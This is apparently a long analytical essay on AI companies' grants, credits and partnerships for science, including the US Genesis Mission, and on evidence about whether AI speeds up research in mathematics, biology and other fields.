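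In July, Anthropic also held its first themed call, for research on rare diseases, after noticing that projects went better when several grantees worked on related questions and exchanged tips. *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), published in October, names 20 partners, including science funders, learned societies, research institutions and individual projects. By then Anthropic had supported hundreds of projects in biology, medicine, physics, chemistry, climate science and mathematics.

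The headline sums are hard to compare with ordinary research grants. Suppose Anthropic gives a laboratory $50,000 of credits, measured at list price.

| Question | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| What would the same use cost at list price? | $50,000 |
| What would a government buyer pay, with a 40% discount? | $30,000 |
| What does Anthropic spend, on average, to provide that much use? | About $7,400 |
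| How much of a technician's salary can the credits pay? | None |

Anthropic offered the 40% discount to American federal, state and local governments in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal*). The $7,400 comes from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, when its revenue was nearly seven times what it spent on serving customers. This figure is an average and excludes the cost of developing the models. If Anthropic has to turn away a paying customer to honour the credits, it loses $50,000 in sales.

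The value to the laboratory also varies. If it would have spent $50,000 on Claude anyway, the credits are as good as cash, because it can spend its own money on something else. If it would have spent only $10,000, the credits free up $10,000, and the other $40,000 buys analysis that the laboratory could not afford or did not think worth the price. The same $50,000 in cash would pay a $75,000-a-year technician for eight months, and in much of biology a technician is what the project lacks.

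Credits also get cheaper for the company to give as its models become more efficient. OpenAI announced its free accounts in the same week that it explained how it had reduced the cost of running its agents, a connection that Constantin (2026) makes in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*. A company can keep the same headline figure from year to year while spending less on it. (The scientists may still come out ahead, if the same credits buy more work.)

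OpenAI values its support for outside science at more than $250 million through 2027. The total includes the free accounts, its work with the US government, and NextGenAI, a $50 million initiative for research institutions, so a good part must be access rather than cash. OpenAI did give $5 million in cash to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine and build on results produced by AI. That money can pay people to do the work that free accounts create.

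### Joint projects

A few institutions work with an AI company's own staff. In February 2026 Anthropic named the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute as its founding partners in the life sciences. The Allen Institute is known for its detailed maps of the brain. Howard Hughes is a large private funder that also runs a research campus, Janelia, where scientists developed a protein sensor that lets researchers watch brain cells fire. Anthropic contributes its knowledge of building AI agents and of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, while the institutes contribute biologists, data and unsolved problems.

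Both institutes make tools and data that other laboratories use. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic's Jonah Cool gave this as a reason for choosing them. If Claude helps one of them release a better dataset, biologists elsewhere benefit without an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic also gets a way to reach the whole field, since thousands of biologists could discover Claude through a tool they use.

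Engineers are probably the most generous thing an AI company can lend. Credits cost the company relatively little, but an engineer who spends a month at a brain institute is not working on the company's products. Unlike credits, engineers can also help a laboratory that has no idea where to start.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest partnership between AI companies and public science is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up American science with AI. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it because it runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The order required the department to connect federal scientific data, those supercomputers and private cloud computing in a single AI platform, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*.

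The department wants the platform to double the productivity and impact of American research spending within a decade, insideHPC reports in *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Success will be hard to judge because economists have no agreed measure of scientific productivity. The mission also goes well beyond basic research, with challenges in energy, health and national security, including one to design weapons faster.

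Federal spending on the Genesis Mission has risen fast. The Department of Energy announced the first $320 million in December 2025. In July 2026 the total passed $5 billion, with more than 15 agencies taking part, according to The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, put in $380 million to set up 20 laboratories where AI helps run experiments.

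#### Who won the awards

More than 5,000 teams applied to the first large call, and the department selected 278 projects, or about one in 18, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to GovConWire.

Companies look much more important if one counts every participant. The winning teams include more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The rules encouraged teams to include companies. In a $293 million funding call, large teams had to have a private partner, while for small teams a partner was welcome but optional, so a university group without one could apply only as a small team.

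Not every company in the programme develops AI. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building an experimental fusion machine, leads one of the 12 larger awards that the department made in October 2026. The 12 awards total $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). MIT leads another, for fundamental research on calculations in particle physics. The University of California San Diego leads a third, which will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold, providing public data for AI.

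#### What the companies pledged

Companies have been joining the mission since it began. Twenty-four signed agreements with the department in December 2025, and in February 2026 the department set up a consortium through which companies could contribute. By July its members had promised more than $800 million. The Department of Energy (2026) describes the contributions as a mixture of computing, credits, access to models, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. In October the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. The two totals may overlap, so adding them could count some pledges twice.

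| Company | Pledge | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, a chip designer | $1 billion | October 2026 |
| AMD, its main American rival | $500 million | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | $200 million | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | $150 million over three years | October 2026 |
| Microsoft | $40 million in credits over three years, and $20 million in engineering help | July 2026 |
| Google | $40 million in AI use and cloud credits, before joining the October pledge | July 2026 |

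Anthropic's figure comes from its *Partnerships*, and Microsoft's from its *Powering America's Genesis Mission* (2026). The two chip designers account for more than 60% of the $2.4 billion, so frontier AI developers are the smaller partners, at least by headline value.

The companies' pledge is nominally worth nearly half the government's $5 billion, but most of it cannot pay for staff and equipment, as federal awards can. If all of Anthropic's $150 million consisted of Claude use at list price, providing it would cost the company about $22 million over the three years at its average rate. Anthropic's agreement with the department also includes a team of engineers, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Partners with DOE to Advance Scientific Discovery Using AI*, and they would be an additional cost.

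Google DeepMind runs a programme that gives all 17 of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories early access to its AI tools for science, according to Google Cloud (2026). In return, DeepMind gets testers with unusual problems and some of the best experimental facilities in the world. Google has also suggested that its Gemini models for government could serve as the department's AI "backbone", which would turn the department from a recipient of gifts into a very large customer.

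### What the companies get back

The most immediate benefit to the companies is learning how scientists use their models. Anthropic expects its joint projects to reveal faults that do not appear in controlled tests. Rosetrees says Anthropic wants feedback from recipients of its credits. OpenAI also asks its participants for feedback.

OpenAI also learns from what scientists type. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in the pilot. All three authors work for OpenAI, and two also hold university posts. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists followed up about a third of requests by asking for clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

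A product team would find this very useful because it shows which tasks the model's first answer is not good enough for. The company can identify those tasks without training on any conversations. The promise about training data still protects scientists from having an unpublished idea turn up in a later model, but the company can learn from their work in other ways.

Scientists also supply hard problems and experimental data. The national laboratories hold decades of such data, much of which an AI company could not produce at any price. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its partnership with the Department of Energy lists those data among the things America should combine with frontier AI. Working with a laboratory's data on a project shows a company what its models cannot yet do, though it does not give the company the right to train on them.

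Future sales are another obvious motive. Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Abrams said the company wants Claude to handle a "meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work, as quoted in Tech.co's *Anthropic Targets Life Sciences Sector with New Claude Tool*. Universities are a good place to start because they train the scientists drug companies later hire. The Australian National University is one of four Australian institutions receiving credits under AI for Science. One of its teams uses Claude to analyse genetic sequencing data from people with rare diseases, and its computing school is building Claude into new courses. Students who learn to program with Claude may well want to use it in their first job.

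Influence is harder to measure. Members of the Genesis consortium join working groups with government scientists, where they can help decide how the national platform develops. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, published a report on the future of federal research on the same day in July that the White House announced the $5 billion. The report recommended that the government direct more money to individual scientists and AI-ready systems and less to universities. AI companies would gain from that change because AI-ready systems need AI. There is no evidence that the companies' pledges led to the recommendation, and the administration was so keen on AI that it might well have made it anyway. But the companies were giving generously to a programme whose leaders were deciding how to spend billions of dollars on products like theirs.

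### What happens when the free year ends

For ordinary accounts, the price risk is small. A research group of ten with six standard and four premium seats on Anthropic's plan pays $720 in the first year and, at today's regular prices, would pay $6,240 in the second. The second bill would be unwelcome, but it's a small fraction of one salary.

Credits are different because a group can come to depend on them. Suppose a group uses $50,000 of credits in six months and builds its whole analysis around having Claude read every image from its microscope. To continue at the same rate, it needs $100,000 a year, which could easily be more than it spends on any one member of staff. If Anthropic declines to renew the credits, the group must find the money, do less or move to another model. Worrying about losing the credits could also make a scientist reluctant to criticise the company in public.

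Moving to another model is easier than changing most scientific equipment. The main AI companies sell similar services, and a scientist can often put the same question to a different model in an afternoon. Switching becomes harder once a group has connected one company's tools to its databases and instruments and tested that everything works together. Claude Science and OpenAI's collection of more than 75 life-science skills are useful partly because they do so much of this connecting, which also makes them harder to replace.

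A supplier can also withdraw a model that scientists still need. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, an early model for writing computer code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to researchers through a special programme.

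How much a model's withdrawal matters depends on what the model did. If it found a mathematical proof or wrote a program, others can check the proof or run the program without it. But if it sorted 100,000 medical records into categories, the records alone are not enough to repeat the work, because a newer model might sort them differently. Readers would then have to trust the original output or check a sample by hand.

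A laboratory can take some easy precautions. It can save the exact model version, instructions and outputs, so that others can inspect the work even if they cannot repeat it. For steps that others will need to rerun, it can use an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and keep. These models usually lag behind the best commercial ones, but many scientific tasks don't need the best. The Department of Energy seems to see some value in them, since its page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists a Genesis Open Models Initiative that it started in August 2026. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it has released for as long as the company exists, but this helps scientists only if Anthropic lets people run them.

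Governments can interrupt access too. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Science in mid-2026, it was preparing to restore worldwide access to its Fable 5 model after the United States lifted export controls. A scientist in Europe who had built a project on Fable 5 could have done nothing to prevent the interruption. Such interruptions are probably the most serious of these risks for universities outside the United States, because they could affect every American supplier at once.

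Scientists do not all get the same service. When Anthropic expanded its programme in August, its Fable models refused professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers might also help someone make a weapon. Biologists and chemists in the programme had to use its Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government to give vetted life scientists access to its more powerful Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. Until more scientists have that access, a free seat gives many biologists less than it gives a mathematician, even though Anthropic began the programme mainly for biology.

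### Are these fair terms?

There is a good case that universities and public laboratories benefit from these partnerships. No university can afford to train a frontier model, and public research budgets rarely cover heavy use of one. A scientist who applies for Anthropic's accounts usually gets an answer within five to seven working days, while federal grants take months, and about 17 out of 18 teams in the first large Genesis call got nothing. Scientists in OpenAI's pilot also say the models save them a lot of time.

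The companies ask very little of scientists. Giving feedback takes a few minutes, and a mathematician who shows OpenAI where its model goes wrong is no worse off for it. OpenAI says it does not want to decide which scientific problems deserve attention. In Outlook Business' *OpenAI's push into research labs explained*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the best approach is to "empower scientists, not to try to figure out everything ...". An account that a scientist can use for any project leaves them more freedom than a grant for a project the company has chosen.

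Competition protects scientists as well. Anthropic and OpenAI launched their account programmes within weeks of each other, and each has since become more generous in at least one respect. A group that dislikes one company's renewal price can try the other's. Demand suggests that scientists like the offer, with up to 65,000 people hoping for the first 10,000 seats at OpenAI. (People do sign up for free things they will hardly use, so this is weaker evidence than the same number of paying customers would be.)

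The terms are less obviously fair among scientists. OpenAI's pilot accepted only selected universities with a high level of research activity, which tend to be well resourced already, even though OpenAI says the benefits of frontier AI should not go only to a few companies and well-resourced laboratories. First-come, first-served grants favour people who hear about them early. Giving a small college money to hire someone who knows how to use the models might do more good than another thousand accounts at large universities.

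Comparing free access with no access also sets a low standard. A tougher test is whether scientists could get better terms by bargaining together. An individual laboratory has to accept the company's renewal price and its date for withdrawing a model. The Department of Energy has much more bargaining power because it has 17 laboratories, data that nobody else has and several companies competing to supply it. It could ask for a fixed price after the free period, or for old models to stay available until the scientists who relied on them have published.

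## Does this spending speed up science?

A grant or a free account can benefit a laboratory without making science faster. Whether science has sped up depends on what is counted, and there are four obvious measures. The number of problems solved is a good measure in mathematics, where a question is either open or settled. The time from a question to a result suits fields that repeat similar experiments. Papers are easy to count in every field, but they are also easy to produce without finding anything out. Useful products, such as approved drugs, matter most to the public and take the longest to arrive. So far AI has changed these four measures by very different amounts.

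### The slow steps set the pace

AI rarely speeds up every part of a research project. If it speeds up a share p of the work, and makes that share k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much extra processors will help a program.

Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, and AI makes four years of early work four times faster. Those four years shrink to one, so the programme takes nine years, or about 1.33 times as fast. Even if AI did the early work instantly, the programme would still take eight years, or only 1.5 times as fast.

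Dario Amodei forecasts a "compressed 21st century" in which biology moves about ten times as fast as before. According to the formula, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work to achieve that, even if it did its share instantly. Vas Narasimhan estimates that AI can do little to shorten the experiments that fill 60% of a drug's development time, which would limit drug development to about 1.7 times its current speed.

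However, the formula assumes that scientists go through the same steps as before, one after another. AI can help them avoid projects that would fail, so more projects succeed even if each one takes as long as before. The value of p can also grow, for example if robots take over laboratory work, and it varies between fields and stages of research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, argue that AI already offers strong tools for design, such as AlphaFold, while its help in finding good questions is subtler.

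### Mathematics has sped up enormously

In mathematics, p is close to 1. A proof needs no cells, patients or instruments, so a model can work on it from start to finish.

The problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them, give some idea of the earlier pace. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list. In the 20 months to August 2025, 111 problems on it went from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026), or between five and six a month. (Some of these were old solutions that people had only just rediscovered.)

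At the start of August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main question. It said each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

A much larger release on 6 October gave something closer to a success rate. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Each took about three hours of computing on average,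 which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the full cost was between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result, which would probably pay a university mathematician for no more than a month or two.

One of the most important results concerned the zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, where a quantity called the real part equals 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out only a thin sliver of the other places where zeros might lie. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had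 thought such a result "complete science fiction". Just over six weeks after the model's proof, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

The broadest count is in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong that ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any one of those years was four. The recent rate is therefore at least 68 times the earlier average.

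AI did more than find counterexamples, which are single cases that prove a general claim wrong. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. AI may have been working through a backlog of problems that happened to suit it, in which case the rate will fall. But the backlog included the Riemann hypothesis, so the problems can't all have been easy.

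Measured by useful products, mathematics has hardly sped up. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a calculation central to audio and image processing. The standard method takes time proportional to n log n for n data points. The new one replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999, a difference too small to matter on any real computer. Aaronson still expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas behind the results and apply them elsewhere. Mathematics has usually become useful this way, though it has often taken decades.

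### What AlphaFold changed in biology

The best evidence from biology is about AlphaFold2, because DeepMind released it in 2021 and biologists keep unusually complete public records of proteins. Solving one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

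Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, first looked at whether biologists stopped doing experiments to determine structures after AlphaFold's release. They counted 61,638 structures that researchers deposited in the public archive between 2017 and early 2024, and found almost no change in the rate of deposits after the release. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period rested on data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

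A prediction cannot fully replace an experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached.

Biologists used AlphaFold's predictions to make their experiments easier. The most common experimental method for finding a protein's structure is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work backwards from the pattern they make. The last step is much quicker if the researcher can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, just under half of projects managed to use this shortcut when no similar structure existed. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points, because a prediction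 could serve as the starting point.

Making the last step easier did not lead to more structures, which the bottleneck formula may explain. Researchers still have to produce the protein, grow the crystal and collect the data, and AlphaFold helps much less with those steps.

Hill and Stein then used a natural experiment to study the rest of protein science. They took 546,646 proteins from a database in which expert curators link each protein to the important papers about it. About 8% of the proteins in the database already had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so predictions added little information about those but suddenly added a lot about the others. If structures matter to research, work on the proteins without known structures should have grown faster after 2021. Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers because the proteins with known structures had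 started with at least nine times as many papers each. Basic research on the proteins that had lacked structures rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on the others.

Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation in zebrafish is an example of the extra research. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other proteins to form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea.

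The 15% to 40% figure is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists work on, but weaker evidence that they discover more in total. If some biologists moved from well-known proteins to obscure ones, the gap between the groups would narrow even without any extra research.

Hill and Stein found no sign of more early drug research. They counted published laboratory tests of whether potential drugs bind to each protein, and saw no increase for the newly predicted ones in the three years after the release. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies never publish many of their tests. But the result fits the idea that biologists have to learn what a protein does before anyone tries to make a drug that acts on it.

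Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found effects that look much larger. In their study of about 5 million publications, patents and other records, researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than comparable researchers who did not. Google DeepMind supported the study but did not control its methods or conclusions.

AlphaFold users submit many more structures than other researchers, yet the total has barely changed, most likely because productive scientists adopted it sooner. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as others to successfully use AlphaFold2 in their research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that they could not rule it out. Even by their figures, users published only 2.5%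 more papers, about the same gain as users of other leading methods in the field.

### What scientists say about their own speed

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT leave no public record comparable to the protein archive, so most of the evidence across fields comes from asking scientists. Liao and colleagues studied the messages of 1,819 scientists, but only about 250 of them answered the questions about speed in OpenAI's survey.

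Scientists who answered the survey estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as fast at work of the same quality, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports their estimates that, without AI, programming would take almost three times as long and developing ideas twice as long. Speeding up one task saves a smaller share of the time spent on a whole project. A scientist who spends a fifth of a project programming, and does it three times as fast, finishes the project only 13% sooner.

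OpenAI's most quoted figure is a forecast that nobody can check yet, in which 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, then estimated when it would happen with AI. About half expected it three to six years sooner, which implies that discovery would be 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast.

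The respondents had applied for free access to ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, says people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse at it. About 45% of respondents said they spend time checking or correcting the model's answers, which is easy to forget when estimating how much time the model saved.

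A randomised trial shows how wrong such estimates can be. In 2025 the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

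Google's survey implies a much smaller gain than OpenAI's. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving an average of just under seven hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week would therefore get almost 47 hours' worth of work done, a speed-up of nearly 1.2 times. The surveys asked different people different questions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be unwise to apply OpenAI's figure of 1.9 to science as a whole.

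Finished papers can serve as a rough check on what scientists say. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares trends before and after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Growth in references per paper slowed sharply in computer science and more than doubled in the health and life sciences. If AI has changed how scientists write papers, it has not pushed every field in the same direction.

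### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, economists thought they had much better evidence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, one group at a time in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper, and newspapers reported it widely.

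In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew the materials field asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and which laboratory had used it. They could not resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper's removal from the website hosting it and said the author was no longer at the university. It did not publish the details, citing student privacy.

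People still cite the paper's figures in arguments about AI and science, though they shouldn't. The paper had seemed to follow AI's effect from the first idea to the finished product, and to use random assignment to rule out the possibility that better scientists simply adopted the tool sooner. No other study of AI in science has done both, so its disappearance left a large gap in the evidence.

### When checking becomes the slow step

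As AI makes proofs and ideas easier to produce, people have more of them to check. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post their papers on the website arXiv, usually before journal review. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the number two years earlier. This count is a poor measure of how fast these fields are advancing, because arXiv's moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose that month, to 42,152. A limit per person does little if the growth comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

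OpenAI put its October results in its own online repository, which held 722 manuscripts on the first day. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a mistaken plus or minus sign, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for mathematics this difficult.

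Errors can spread because some of the manuscripts depend on others. One of them answers a famous question about whether an algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, additions and multiplications, if it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a careful reader has to check all three papers.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes most of this work. A computer checks every step, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. This can be quick when the statement is short, as with the zeta function result, which takes nine lines to state and uses the standard definition of the function. By 10 October OpenAI had supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of its 372 results. For the rest, mathematicians must read the argument themselves or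 wait for a person or, quite possibly, an AI to translate it into Lean.

Besides asking outside experts to organise reviews of the manuscripts, OpenAI is helping to pay for such work. It is contributing $5 million to a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics. The foundation announced the effort on 15 October. Researchers will apply to it for help funding workshops, conferences and other work on assessing AI-assisted results, and will help develop standards for reviewing them. The $15 million includes money and resources such as AI tools, and Anthropic's and the foundation's shares are not public.

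The whole sum would come to about $40,000 for each of the 372 October results, several times what each cost to produce, but it will also have to cover later results. This is a sensible use of the companies' money because they created the extra work. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics complained about the release that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Critics widely mocked the complaint. It has more force as an objection to being left with hundreds of papers to read than as an objection to proving theorems, since mathematicians rarely wait for anyone to ask them to do that.

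A correct proof can also be useless to a mathematician who doesn't understand it. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. An expert who sees such a connection can try the technique on a third problem, but a certificate that the proof is correct wouldn't reveal the connection. Aaronson regards this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. In that case, this bottleneck may be temporary.

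Laboratory science has a different bottleneck, which is testing ideas. A biologist with 50 good ideas and the staff to test five a year gains little from having 500. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent verifying AI output.

### Will the speed-up reach experimental science?

AI can try many approaches to a proof in an afternoon because it finds out quickly which ones fail. A laboratory whose experiments each take three weeks gets only 17 rounds a year. Sceptics infer that the progress in mathematics is weak evidence of similar progress in medicine or materials.

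They can also argue that AlphaFold had advantages that few other scientific problems offer. Its task was easy to state, it could learn from a public archive, and a regular blind contest measured its progress. Nobody has comparable data on how a brain develops Alzheimer's disease, for example. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson similarly conclude that AI can enable progress on a bottleneck that is clearly defined and for which data already exist.

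Optimists reply that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed, even if it cannot make each one faster. In Anthropic's protein-design experiment, for example, Claude needed roughly three to five designs for each success, compared with seven to ten in typical projects. The bottleneck formula leaves out this kind of gain because it holds the amount of work fixed.

Experimental scientists also do plenty of work that resembles mathematics or programming, such as analysing data, writing code and planning the next experiment. A model that has become better at long chains of reasoning should help with all of these. Robots could extend the gains to some of the physical work.

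The optimists seem to be right about fields where experiments are quick and cheap, such as protein design, where research has already begun to speed up. The sceptics have the stronger case on drugs, at least for the next several years, because trials remain slow and Hill and Stein found no rise even in early drug research. The two sides disagree most about whether AI can choose experiments so well that scientists need far fewer of them. The protein result suggests that it sometimes can, but those proteins only had to stick to a target in a laboratory, which is much easier to predict than whether a drug will help a patient.

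### What would have happened without company money?

Where science has sped up, the companies deserve credit only for the part of the speedup that would not have happened without them. DeepMind's AlphaFold probably brought accurate prediction of protein structures forward by several years. In the field's blind prediction contest, a score of 90 out of 100 counts as matching the accuracy of an experiment. The winners rarely scored above 40 in the years up to 2016. DeepMind entered in 2018 and scored nearly 60, then nearly 90 two years later.

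Academic scientists would presumably have solved the problem of predicting protein structures eventually. In July 2021, less than eight months after DeepMind announced its result, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a free program that came close to matching it. But Baker's group had seen DeepMind describe its approach and knew that the problem was solvable. DeepMind's spending could speed up the work only because the company could build on decades of publicly funded protein structures and on methods that academics had developed for comparing related proteins.

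Universities can also transform a field without a company. Cryo-electron microscopy, which freezes proteins and images them with electrons, grew out of academic work on instruments. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports experts' view that the technique changed experimental practice throughout structural biology, while AlphaFold's early influence was greatest among computational researchers.

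The results in mathematics came from models that no university could have paid to train. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have built powerful models anyway, because programmers and businesses pay for them. Once such a model is on sale, any mathematician with a few thousand dollars can use it to work on an open problem. The companies' scientific teams worked with models that nobody outside could use yet, so their main contribution was probably to bring the results forward by some months. They may also have made the models better at mathematics.

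By this standard, some of the less glamorous spending may achieve more per dollar. For example, no customer would have paid for the tumour measurements that the OpenAI Foundation is funding, though it is too early to know whether they will lead to anything.

OpenAI could measure how much its free accounts add to scientists' research by comparing what the winners and losers of its lottery for the first 10,000 places publish over the next few years. Because places were assigned by lottery, the two groups should have been much alike on average. The comparison would be far more informative than asking the winners whether they feel faster. Some losers will have bought their own accounts or joined the programme later, which would shrink the difference. Those who bought accounts would still belong in the comparison, because a free account adds little for a scientist who would have paid for one.

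## Does company money change which questions are studied?

Science can speed up while important questions go unstudied. A company can influence what scientists study in four ways. It can fund some projects and not others. It can hire researchers away from universities to work on what it needs. It can decide who uses its computing power and data. And it can supply tools that work much better on some problems than on others, which draws scientists towards those problems. Only the first requires anyone at the company to have a view about which science matters.

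Most studies of company influence cover AI research itself, where technology companies have been active longest. In biology, physics and the other natural sciences, researchers have mostly measured the effect of AI tools, regardless of who paid for them. Nobody seems to have measured how AI companies' grants and credits have changed which topics natural scientists choose.

### Choosing the projects

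When a funder announces a theme, scientists who already work on it apply, and a few others adjust their plans to fit. Their papers give other researchers something to build on, so the theme can keep attracting work after the funding ends. Anthropic's 2026 call for projects on rare diseases could have this effect.

But in a 2020 study of targeted grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, Kyle Myers found that it took a lot of money to move established scientists even slightly away from their usual topics. An offer of $50,000 in credits will probably attract mainly people who already wanted to do similar work.

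In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year of data.

| | Company money | Public or non-profit money | No declared funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
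| Median citations per paper | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of the work cited | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | About 5 years |
| Share of references going to the ten fields that company-funded papers cite most | 77% | 75% | 72% |

The difference in citations is large, but the others are small. Company-funded papers cite work that is about seven weeks more recent than the work publicly funded papers cite. They also cite one another about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups. However, the other two groups have an even stronger tendency to cite their own papers, so singling out company-funded research as an echo chamber is misleading.

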